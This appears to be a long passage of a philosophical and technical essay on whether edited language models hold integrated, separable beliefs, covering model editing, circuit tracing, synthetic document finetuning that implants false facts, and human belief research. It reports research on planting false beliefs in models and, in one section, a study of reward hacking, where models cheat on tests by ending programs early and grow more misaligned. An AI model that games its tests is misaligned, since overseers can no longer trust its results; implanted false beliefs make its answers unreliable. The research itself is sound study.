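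The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned Dallas, so the later layers must have used the state that the researchers put in. Similar replacements worked for places that aren't American states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

This is much closer to propositional modularity than anything in Network A. The Texas state has a recognisable meaning, its effects fit that meaning, and the researchers could change it while leaving the request for a capital in place. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports related evidence from a small transformer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state for the middle entity in a two-step question with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training this made the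 model answer wrongly, but later the model could use either state, and its accuracy on new two-step questions rose at about the same time. The model had developed a state for the entity that no longer depended on which fact it came from.

The Dallas experiment resembles Clouseau's choice between two grounds for his conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. They traced and replaced the Texas features, and showed that the longer route was active on this occasion and strong enough to determine the answer. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a person may use both grounds at once, so the shortcut is no objection.

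However, this evidence comes from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what happens in the model. One clear case is enough to show that a trained network can use a discrete state in this way, but not how often models do.

### Are these states beliefs?

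Ramsey and colleagues would probably repeat their objection that patterns of activity don't last the way beliefs do, since the Texas state disappears once the model finishes with the prompt. They also argued that people hold an enormous number of beliefs at once, while a network has at most one pattern of activity at any time. This is less of a problem for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for Dallas, Texas and capitals are active together, but the objection still holds because most of what the model knows is inactive at any moment.

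The model's internal "Texas" state also has the wrong content to be a belief. It represents a concept, whereas a belief would be something like "Dallas is in Texas". The state is better understood as an intermediate conclusion that the model reaches by using such a belief.

A more promising candidate for the belief is whatever in the weights leads from Dallas to Texas. Ramsey and colleagues allow for something like this in networks where single units or small groups of units represent particular features of the world. They say that a strong connection from the first to the second of two such units or groups might count as representing that if the first feature is present, so is the second. They excluded these networks from their argument, which concerns only networks whose units have no clear interpretation. If the features that Lindsey and colleagues found are real parts of the model, the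 model may belong partly with the excluded networks.

Caution is warranted because the features belong to a network that only approximates the model, and because the connections between them were calculated for one prompt at a time, with the model's attention held fixed. A connection in such a diagram may therefore combine the effects of many weights, all of which are also used for other facts.

Ramsey and colleagues also rejected the idea that beliefs are dispositions to produce patterns of activity, because they could not make sense of the claim that one such disposition helped produce a particular answer while another did not. That claim makes sense in the Dallas case, where the model's disposition to go from Dallas to Texas contributed to "Austin", and its disposition to go from Oakland to California did not until the researchers activated the California features themselves.

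The remaining claim in their reply is that these dispositions are inseparable in the weights. Replacing activations can't test this because it doesn't change the weights, but an editing experiment could. Suppose an edit placed Dallas in California. If the Dallas question then activated the California features and produced "Sacramento", while a question about Houston still activated Texas, the same lasting change would be both separate from its neighbours and available for further inference. An edit that only made the model output "California" when asked directly about Dallas would fail this test. The results from GPT-J suggest that an edit to Dallas's location has a reasonable chance of passing, because that location is the first fact in the chain. Changing the capital of Texas would be harder.

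## Do consequences follow when a fact is taught in another way?

An edited model may still place the Colosseum in Italy. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives three possible explanations for such failures. The editing method may have worked poorly. The model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, however it learns about a change. Or we may be wrong to expect consistency, because the model was trained to reproduce text by many authors who disagree with one another.

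On this last view, a language model simulates people and has no beliefs of its own. Any belief belongs to the author it is imitating. An edit has no speaker or source, so it is unclear whose belief it changes, and the new fact might disappear when a prompt calls for a different author. Developers also train chat models to give truthful, consistent answers, which may give a model a single set of beliefs, but nobody knows to what extent.

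There is also reason to doubt the method even if the model has beliefs. A model's main training uses a fixed body of text, and its later training uses a fixed set of human judgements. Neither requires the model to take in news and work out what else has changed, so a few steps of training on "Rome is in France" may not cause anything like belief revision.

To narrow down why a model misses the consequences of an edited fact, we can teach the same model the fact in other ways. If it then draws those consequences, it already had the ability to do so. If it misses them with every method, the cause is more likely to be the model than the editing method.

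### Stating the fact in the prompt

LLaMA did much better on RippleEdits with in-context editing than after ROME edits. In *RippleCOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) added worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the steps that connect them, and the answer. For example, if the new fact is that the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia, and the question asks for her country's head of state, the steps go from Kemper to Croatia and from Croatia to Zoran Milanović.

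The table gives the percentage of questions that two small models answered correctly. Vicuna-7B is a version of LLaMA trained on conversations.

| Method | GPT-J, *MQuAKE* | GPT-J, RippleEdits | Vicuna-7B, *MQuAKE* | Vicuna-7B, RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18.1 | 48.4 | 12.2 | 68.7 |
| MEMIT | 12.3 | 50.2 | 9.0 | 59.3 |
| Fact in the prompt | 67.2 | 26.1 | 20.6 | 82.0 |
| Fact and "Think step by step" | 59.3 | 30.2 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
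| Fact and worked examples | 81.7 | 47.5 | 87.3 | 89.8 |

Vicuna answered 87.3% of the multi-step questions when it was given the new fact and some examples to follow, but only 12.2% after a ROME edit. Most of its failures after editing therefore can't come from an inability to combine facts in writing. Writing out the steps also avoids the problem of looking up a fact too late in the model's layers. Once the model has written "Croatia", it can look up Croatia's head of state in its early layers, as it would for a direct question.

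The testing was lenient, though. The examples came from *MQuAKE* itself, and Zhao and colleagues picked those most similar to the question. They also asked each question in three wordings and counted a success if any answer contained the right name. Just telling these models to think step by step usually lowered their scores. On RippleEdits, GPT-J did slightly better after weight edits than with the full method.

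A fact in the prompt is also a poor substitute for a belief. A person asked to imagine that Kemper is Croatian can name her head of state without believing she is Croatian. To test whether a model can use a new fact it has stored, researchers need a method that changes the weights but works differently from ROME.

### Training on documents that take the fact for granted

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook chapters, academic papers and other texts that all present the new fact as true. They then train the target model to predict these texts word by word, much as it learned its other facts. They don't try to find where the model stores the old fact.

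In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 24 false facts from four classes, usually one at a time.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 |
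| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers wrote a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and some of the consequences. For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and turned each into an edit. For document training, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

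They then measured belief depth, which they define by three properties. A deep belief is general, meaning the model uses it in tasks and reasoning that only indirectly involve it. It is robust, meaning it survives scrutiny and argument. The model's activations also represent it in the same way as the model's genuine knowledge.

One of the implanted claims is that cakes are usually baked at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, and asked about safety procedures in commercial bakeries. They also asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear out at a different rate. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the false claim, and had a second model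 argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

Another language model classified each answer as fitting the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either. The results differed sharply between methods.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds |
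| Robustness | Belief often collapses | Fails | Mostly holds |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually reads the false fact as true | Poor | Usually reads the false fact as true |
| Stricter truth probe | Detects the false fact | Detects the false fact | Misses only the most plausible facts |

Egregious facts were the main exception to the successes. Results for events after the end of the training data are weaker evidence than the others, because the false version was often more plausible to the unedited model than what really happened.

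Since Llama 3.3 70B drew consequences after document training that it didn't draw after AlphaEdit, much of the failure must come from AlphaEdit. But the comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it works best with a short subject and a short object, and many of the claims had neither. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding "2022 Kansas abortion" identifies it, but makes the key at the edited word a mixture of everything before it. AlphaEdit also did poorly at logical generalization on the simple triples in *SUIT*, so the complexity of these facts can't be the whole explanation. It was also given far less text than document training, but its results didn't consistently improve when Slocum and colleagues gave it many more rewordings of each claim.

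In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the training method and the number of texts (40,000) the same, but varied how many different prompts they used to generate the texts. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the same description. Models trained on these answered direct questions about as well as the others did, but were much worse at applying the fact in indirect tests. The variety of the text therefore made much of the difference, and ordinary training can produce the same failure as a ROME edit, in which the model repeats a fact but doesn't use it.

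### Beliefs and roles

Training Llama on false facts in documents written like articles and textbooks changed how it wrote code and argued with an opponent. After training on English documents alone, it also gave answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean that fitted the false facts. If the model were only imitating different authors, the implanted facts should have affected some kinds of text and not others.

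Slocum and colleagues came closer to distinguishing belief from role-play by changing how they presented the falsehoods. In one test, they began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice made little difference except for egregious falsehoods, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked. In another test, they trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the falsehoods were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the falsehoods.

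So Llama can learn a false claim as part of a role, where it affects only the answers given in that role, or learn it in a way that affects its usual answers. This counts somewhat against the view that Llama has only roles, though one could reply that its usual answers come from one more role, which further training has made the default. The two descriptions differ little for editing, because the default role has a fairly stable set of answers that an edit can change.

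That set isn't entirely stable. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It isn't clear which of these responses reflects what the model believes.

Reasoning at length did little to weaken the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on six such facts. They then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. This had a negligible effect on its answers, and the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, but it still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models no reason to question their own beliefs.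 If so, a reasoning model may draw consequences from a new fact without checking it against old ones, although inferential integration requires both.

The evidence from activations is mixed. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But prompting produced the same result, even though models often abandoned prompted beliefs in debate. The probe therefore doesn't distinguish a belief from a convincing instruction.

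The stricter probe had to generalise from other implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each. After document training, the probe still identified most of the false facts. It missed all the false events set after the training data ended and three of the five set before. Identifying a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probe may have picked up other peculiarities. For example, the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

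### Did the models infer the consequences or learn them?

Varied documents may help because they teach many of the consequences directly. If some of the 40,000 documents discuss worn-out ovens in bakeries, a model can estimate the maintenance budget without inferring anything. Document training would then resemble ChainEdit, which writes in the consequences one by one.

Practical experience gives some support to this suspicion. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, mostly with OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but didn't use it in a task where it mattered. For example, a document saying that EU regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how the model rewrites a program. Documents closer to the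 task helped, such as ones about how EU rules require a particular kind of error handling in that sort of program, but writing these comes close to teaching the consequence itself.

The LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to measure how document training affects related claims in two small Llama 3 models. After the models were trained on false baking instructions, the probability that the probe assigned to the implanted claim rose by 0.53 in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 8-billion-parameter model. For related claims, the probability rose by an average of 0.27 in the smaller model and fell by an average of 0.02 in the larger one.

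Related claims did change in the larger model after it learned that the results of sums depend on where you do them. Their average probability rose by 0.16 and that of their negations fell by 0.26, as logic requires. By contrast, edits to Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship also made the negated statement more likely. The test used only 20 related claims per fact, and some were loosely connected to it. For example, a new dwarf planet makes it a little more likely that schools have updated their science lessons, but a sensible reader might not change their mind about that.

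Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, provide better evidence that models can infer consequences. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They then put a new fact in the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and has moved to the Himalayas. They might then ask the model which national capital in North America has the highest altitude. The training documents didn't cover this fact or its consequences, so a model that answers "New York" has combined the tag with other information it had learned.

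Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as showing belief only if it used the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions about new facts, the untrained model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. Adding facts helped more than adding documents about each fact, which made little difference beyond about 100 documents. On questions about causal consequences and rough estimates, the trained model came close to models trained on documents about the fact being tested. The exception was events after the end of the training data, where it tended to mention the source of the fact.

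Part of the improvement was that the model cited the prompt as its source less often. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of answers that used the new fact rose from 30% to 57%, and the share that used it without citing the prompt rose from 8% to 32%. Before this training, the model could already draw some of the consequences, but it usually said that the premise came from the prompt.

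However, the new fact never enters the weights, and the model abandoned it more easily when a user pushed back than it did a fact implanted with its own documents. A second stage of training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, raised the scores further. But as Sutradhar and Roger point out, this may only have taught the model not to mention the source.

They therefore also looked at the model's activations, using a method that translates the states of middle layers into words. When the untrained model handled a false fact, words like "false" and "incorrect" often came up. In the trained model, these words came up about as rarely for false statements inside the tag as for true facts, but more often when the same false statements were outside it. The model had learned a general way of treating tagged sentences as known. This is useful evidence about its ability to infer,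 but less useful evidence about how it stores individual facts.

This and the Vicuna results make it unlikely that models fail after editing because they are generally unable to draw consequences, at least when they can write out their reasoning. Models do worse when they have to combine stored facts without writing anything down.

### A whole world and a single belief

The success of document training is good evidence of integration but much weaker evidence of separability, because the researchers never add just one belief. In the universe context for one of their false facts, traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci numbers, a Dr. Elena Marconi discovered the effect in 2018, and an institute in Oxford analyzed 14 million trades. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to repair a trading program, it built the supposed effect into the code and cited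 both Marconi and the institute, so it had acquired a small set of beliefs that support one another.

A good reason to implant facts this way is that a universe context can specify what follows from an edit. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same, and a bare edit leaves this open. But a universe context settles such questions only by deciding some of the consequences in advance. A test of separability would instead have to check whether the model could learn the baking temperature without the invented experts and the theory of caramelisation that came with it. Training on paraphrases of one short claim would be closer to that, and the results with less varied text suggest that the model would then repeat the claim without making much use of it.

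Teaching a model a fact can also cause spillover, where the model mentions the fact when it isn't relevant. Without precautions, a model trained to believe that the ALS drug Relyvrio did very well in trials brought it up when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker, and in some experiments the web pages too, because their models weren't using the facts enough. Precautions against spillover can therefore also keep a model from using a fact where it is relevant.

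Other damage is less visible. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that, in its larger model, the average gap between the probabilities for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false facts. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so the falsehood of the training facts may not be the cause. Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on documents about a single false fact also became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones.

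None of this shows that the facts are inseparable. Document training wasn't designed to make the smallest possible change, and one result hints that the change could be compact. Slocum and colleagues restricted training to a rank-one change in each adjusted weight matrix, the same form that ROME uses for its single matrix. The model learned the fact poorly after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it held the fact about as strongly as a model trained in the usual way. Producing an integrated belief may therefore take a lot of varied text but only a simple change to each matrix. This result doesn't show how many other facts such a change disturbs.

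### Why basic knowledge resists

Egregious facts were harder to implant than the others and easier to dislodge. Quine's web of belief could explain this, because a new law of gravity conflicts with many other beliefs, whereas few depend on whether Dustin Johnson changed leagues. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require beliefs to be connected, is that the model has read the correct law of gravity far more often than any report about Johnson, so it takes more text to outweigh it.

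The effect of extra documents fits the simpler explanation well. Belief in subtle falsehoods and in events before the end of the training data was already high after 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious facts kept rising up to 40,000. The variety of documents also mattered more for egregious facts. When Slocum and colleagues used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 for the same amount of training, belief in one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50%.

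They also looked for ways to predict how well each of the 24 facts would take hold. The probability that the original model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test explained nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. When they asked the model to rate how conceivable each claim was, its ratings predicted success less well. A conflict with the rest of the web ought to show up in such ratings, so their weaker predictions slightly favour the simpler explanation, though models may just be bad at rating plausibility. The probabilities don't favour either explanation, because they reflect everything the model has learned, including connections between facts.

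If beliefs form a web, reflection should also weaken an egregious belief, because it brings more of the conflicting beliefs to mind. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had no consistent effect even on egregious facts. The model rarely changed sides on these, but when it did, it usually moved towards the truth, as expected. The contradictory answers about gravity fit either explanation. The request to find errors might have led the model to compare the new law with other physics, or it might have brought back the old law, which the model had never lost.

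*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that, among claims related to the implanted fact, those with probabilities near 0 or 1 shifted more than those near the middle, while unrelated claims showed no such pattern. This seems to count against entrenchment altogether, but a belief can be held confidently without being central to the web. We can be certain that there are brick houses on Elm Street and still give up the belief at once when we find none. A claim that starts near 0 also has more room to rise. The change in arithmetic looks like a more direct challenge to entrenchment, since the larger model lost a belief as central as the rules for sums, along with some related beliefs. However, this took 80,000 documents, twice as many as the baking instructions took, and the probe had given the absurd claim a probability of 0.40 before any training, so it may not have measured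 that belief very well.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what Llama 3.3 70B learns later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in unrelated ways, apparently because they already associate cheating with bad conduct. Training the model with a prompt that said cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour. They tried to get the same protection from 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

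The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs against their 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents did shape later learning. After reading that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their results, a model that learned to cheat judged actions that way more often when answering ethical questions. This took 59 million tokens, whereas 200 million had failed to break the old association.

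Jose and Stastny suggest that even 200 million tokens may be too few, given the hundreds of billions or more in a model's original training. They also suspect that training on their documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and misconduct. The old association may have come from more text, been connected to more of what the model had learned, or both, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations either. It does show that a belief can pass the tests of generality and robustness without replacing an older one in the model's later learning.

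So far, the amount of contrary text explains the results about as well as a web of connected beliefs does, and with fewer assumptions. A fair test would compare facts that appear equally often in the training text but differ in how much depends on them. One such fact could be the temperature for baking cakes, which countless recipes repeat but from which hardly anything else follows. If it were as hard to change as an equally common statement of a physical law, the web of beliefs would add little to the explanation.

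## Must a state spread its consequences to count as a belief?

When an edited model places Rome in France but leaves the Colosseum in Italy, it may have a new belief with some consequences missing, or it may have no such belief. If the edit didn't produce a belief, it can't be an example of one belief changing while the others stayed the same. Philosophers debated how much a state must do to count as a belief long before language models existed, and the stricter standards fit human beliefs poorly too.

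### Information that nobody believes

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers an English speaker who has never studied grammar. She can tell that a new sentence is ungrammatical but can't explain how she knows. Suppose her mind does this by consulting stored rules, which Stich doubts but uses as a simple example. Each rule carries information and helps produce her beliefs about sentences, yet it would be odd to say that she believes the rule. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning that they fall short of belief.

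He thinks they lack two features that beliefs have. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it when asked, whereas they can't report the rules of their grammar. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that a grammatical rule is correct, while a speaker merely has the rule stored. Both then learn that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker won't, because her stored rule affects little besides how she understands and judges sentences.

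Subdoxastic states are also hard to produce by inference from beliefs. To judge depth, the visual system registers tiny differences between the images on the two retinas. A person could come to believe there was such a difference by reading an instrument or hearing it from someone she trusts. But probably no belief could put her visual system into the state that carries the same information.

After a ROME edit, a language model reports the new fact when asked about it in nearly any wording, so the fact meets at least the reporting part of Stich's first condition. But the fact has few of the inferential connections. Stich ended his paper by asking why the two features go together in people, and guessed that it was no accident, but an edited language model can evidently have the first without much of the second.

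Stich's standard concerns the inferences a belief could take part in, so a belief can meet it without producing every consequence. He grants that people don't draw every possible inference from their beliefs, that some inferences they do draw are invalid, and that some valid ones may be psychologically impossible. A model that misses the consequence for the Colosseum could therefore still believe that Rome is in France, if the new fact could lead to many other conclusions. Some edited facts do lead to further conclusions. After PMET edits, GPT-J usually answered two-step questions correctly when the edit changed the first fact in the chain, but hardly ever when it changed the second. PMET therefore seems to produce something fairly close to a belief when it edits the first fact, and something close to a stored grammar rule when it edits the second.

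Stich later helped write the definition of propositional modularity, which includes a causal requirement. A state that only changed one answer would hardly meet that requirement, even if an editor could insert and remove it cleanly.

### The rat and the generality constraint

Wright (1986) discusses an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a rat that has been sick after eating a certain food avoids it from then on. Evans thought we shouldn't seriously say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, because beliefs interact with desires and intentions to produce behaviour. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may throw it away, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy, depending on what she wants, but the rat just doesn't eat it. An edit that makes a model produce "France" whenever it reads "Rome" may create a disposition like the rat's.

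In 1982, Evans proposed a related condition on thoughts, the generality constraint, which Clapp and Duhau examine in detail in *Varieties of the generality constraint*. If someone can think that $a$ is $F$, she must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$, for every property $G$ she has a conception of, and that $b$ is $F$, for every other thing $b$ she can think about. For example, someone who can think that Rome is in France and can also think about Milan and Spain must be able to think that Milan is in France and that Rome is in Spain. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense, so a person can think that two is prime without being able to think that Caesar is prime.

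The generality constraint differs from Stich's condition because it concerns which thoughts a person can entertain, whether or not she believes them or infers anything from them. A model can process "Milan is in France" to reject it. An edit's failure to change the model's answers about the Colosseum therefore doesn't violate the constraint.

Other failures might violate Evans's generality constraint, depending on how we interpret it. Clapp and Duhau point out that it leaves open what kind of ability it requires, what entertaining a thought involves, and how many of the recombined thoughts the person must be able to entertain. The constraint is implausible if all three answers are demanding, and nearly trivial if all three are undemanding. Evans took entertaining a thought to involve knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. The edits to Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship look like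 failures by that standard, because they also raised the probability of the statement that he is not a Syrian citizen. This suggests that the models had little grasp of what it would be for him to be Syrian.

But Evans conceded that people's thoughts may only approximately meet the constraint, and *The generality of particular thought* rejects the strong version in favour of a weaker one. The constraint gives us some reason to doubt that the DiCaprio edits produced a belief, but no reason to require every belief to spread to its consequences.

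### The warehouse fire

People also keep using information they know to be false. In 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet there contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. For some readers, a later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Johnson and Seifert then asked questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Readers often still referred to the paint and gas, even when they remembered the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

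One explanation was that people draw further conclusions from a false claim and fail to find and revise them all when they learn it is false. If so, an early correction should help, because the reader has drawn fewer conclusions by then. Johnson and Seifert corrected some readers immediately and others later, and both groups drew about the same number of inferences from the false claim. Giving readers another cause for the fire did reduce the effect. Readers seem to have kept relying on the paint partly because the story made less sense without it.

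The effect is real but usually small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in a meta-analysis and found that corrections don't completely remove the influence of false information. The average correlation was −0.05, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the groups being compared are the same size, we can convert a correlation into a difference in standard deviations:

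$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} \approx -0.10$$

The remaining influence is thus about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked less well when people had encountered the false claim several times, when its source was credible, or when the correction was delayed. Coherent corrections worked better, which fits Johnson and Seifert's finding about alternative causes.

These readers seem to have believed the correction, since they could remember it and it mostly influenced their answers as it should have. If a belief had to change everything that follows from it, they would not count as having believed it.

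### Nassau Street

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. Even if both directions were off by the full 20 degrees, the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

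Lewis denied that he had ever believed the contradiction. He described his beliefs as broken into overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. In one fragment the street ran east to west, and in another the railway ran north to south. Both fragments included the belief that the two were parallel, but no fragment contained all three beliefs. When he combined the fragments, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

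Lewis seems to have had beliefs about Nassau Street, since he could presumably use them to find his way or give someone directions. A belief can therefore lack connections to some of its consequences if it's well connected to others.

Some editing results look like fragmentation. After GPT-J was edited to give Hartford as the capital of Spain, it answered "Hartford" when a question named Spain and "Madrid" when the question only implied it. But each of Lewis's fragments was a usable map of the town, whereas an edit may change little more than the answers to a few rewordings of one question.

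*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses cases in which what people say conflicts with what they do. According to the view it criticises, only the state behind what they say is a belief, because that state is more sophisticated, for example in how well it is connected to other beliefs by inference. The paper argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than this view supposes and non-verbal states more so. Both meet the standard imperfectly, so both are equally good candidates for belief. If a state had to meet the standard perfectly to be a belief, people would have very few beliefs.

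### Do models fail as people do?

Edited models seem to miss far more consequences than people do in these examples, although we can't directly compare RippleEdits scores with a tenth of a standard deviation. The readers in the fire experiment had also just read the story, which is more like stating a fact in a model's prompt than changing its weights. Models often draw more of the consequences when the fact is in the prompt.

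The failures also differ in kind. Johnson and Seifert's readers went back to the old claim, whereas most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined after ROME edits were evasive, wrong or irrelevant answers. A reader who forgot to apply the correction would blame the paint, but wouldn't usually blame something unrelated to the story. Guo and colleagues' edits to facts about athletes are a closer match, because some of them hid the old answer without removing it.

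People also find it fairly easy to fix inconsistent beliefs. Lewis only had to notice the conflict. For a model, the nearest equivalent to noticing is a prompt that states the fact connecting the edit to its consequence. In *ChainEdit*, such prompts helped Llama 3 a good deal with compositional questions but much less with logical generalization.

The result for negated statements has no obvious human counterpart. Someone who hears that DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen doesn't become more inclined to say that he isn't one. This may be partly because of how such small models handle "not", but if a state raises the probability of both a claim and its negation to about the same extent, it is hard to see why we should call it a belief in the claim.

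The human evidence therefore rules out a requirement of complete integration, but it doesn't make every successful edit a belief.

### Four criteria for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria for belief specifically for language models. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, see everything that happens inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a way the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark to work out what to output. Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

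Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, using linear probes on hidden states and on single attention heads.

| Criterion | What the representation must do | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark sentences correctly where we would expect the model to know the answer | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Give consistent results for rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences | Moderate |
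| Uniformity | Work in the same way across different subjects | Present after training on diverse data |
| Use | Affect the output as a belief would | Changing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed behaviour |

Meeting a single criterion isn't enough for a state to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in affirmative sentences.

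The criterion of use guards against a different mistake, counting information as a belief when a probe can find it but the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone about to go out in the rain. Researchers then change its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the original representation.

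Mendozza and Søgaard think their results support the view that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Of the four criteria, coherence is the closest to inferential integration, and it has the weakest result. Larger models may not solve this. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (2026) found that consistency didn't improve with size alone. Further training on code and mathematical text did improve it, but the models with this training also made more logical errors.

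Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to say how a model's beliefs should change when its weights do, so an edit doesn't violate their criteria merely because its consequences don't spread. But the coherence requirement still applies to the edited model. If the model represents as true that Rome is in France, that the Colosseum is in Rome and that the Colosseum is in Italy, it is inconsistent, whatever it represented before the edit.

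However, one inconsistent set of sentences has little effect on the coherence of a whole model. The criteria assess the model's general way of marking truth, not its belief about Rome. A model could therefore meet all four without having separable beliefs. Even if one direction in its activations marks truth for every sentence, an editor may not be able to change the weights behind one sentence without affecting another.

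### Behaviour before mechanisms

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify beliefs, even when they predict truth accurately. One reason is that people can accept a claim without believing it. A builder might plan for the highest quote she has received, although she expects to pay less. Such a claim guides her plans, has to fit with her other assumptions and may come up in many situations, so it could pass much the same tests as a belief. Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same from one practical situation to another, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary both the evidence and the stakes.

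Fragmented beliefs raise a similar problem. If each context brings out a different fragment, a probe trained on one set of sentences is unlikely to show the fragmentation. To detect it in Lewis, someone would have had to ask him about the street on one occasion and the railway on another.

Friedman and Duede therefore want research to start from behaviour in varied settings. They use an example from neuroscience about weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals were mainly communication and that prey produce much narrower ones. Tests with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the weights, the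 prompts, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model can draw on.

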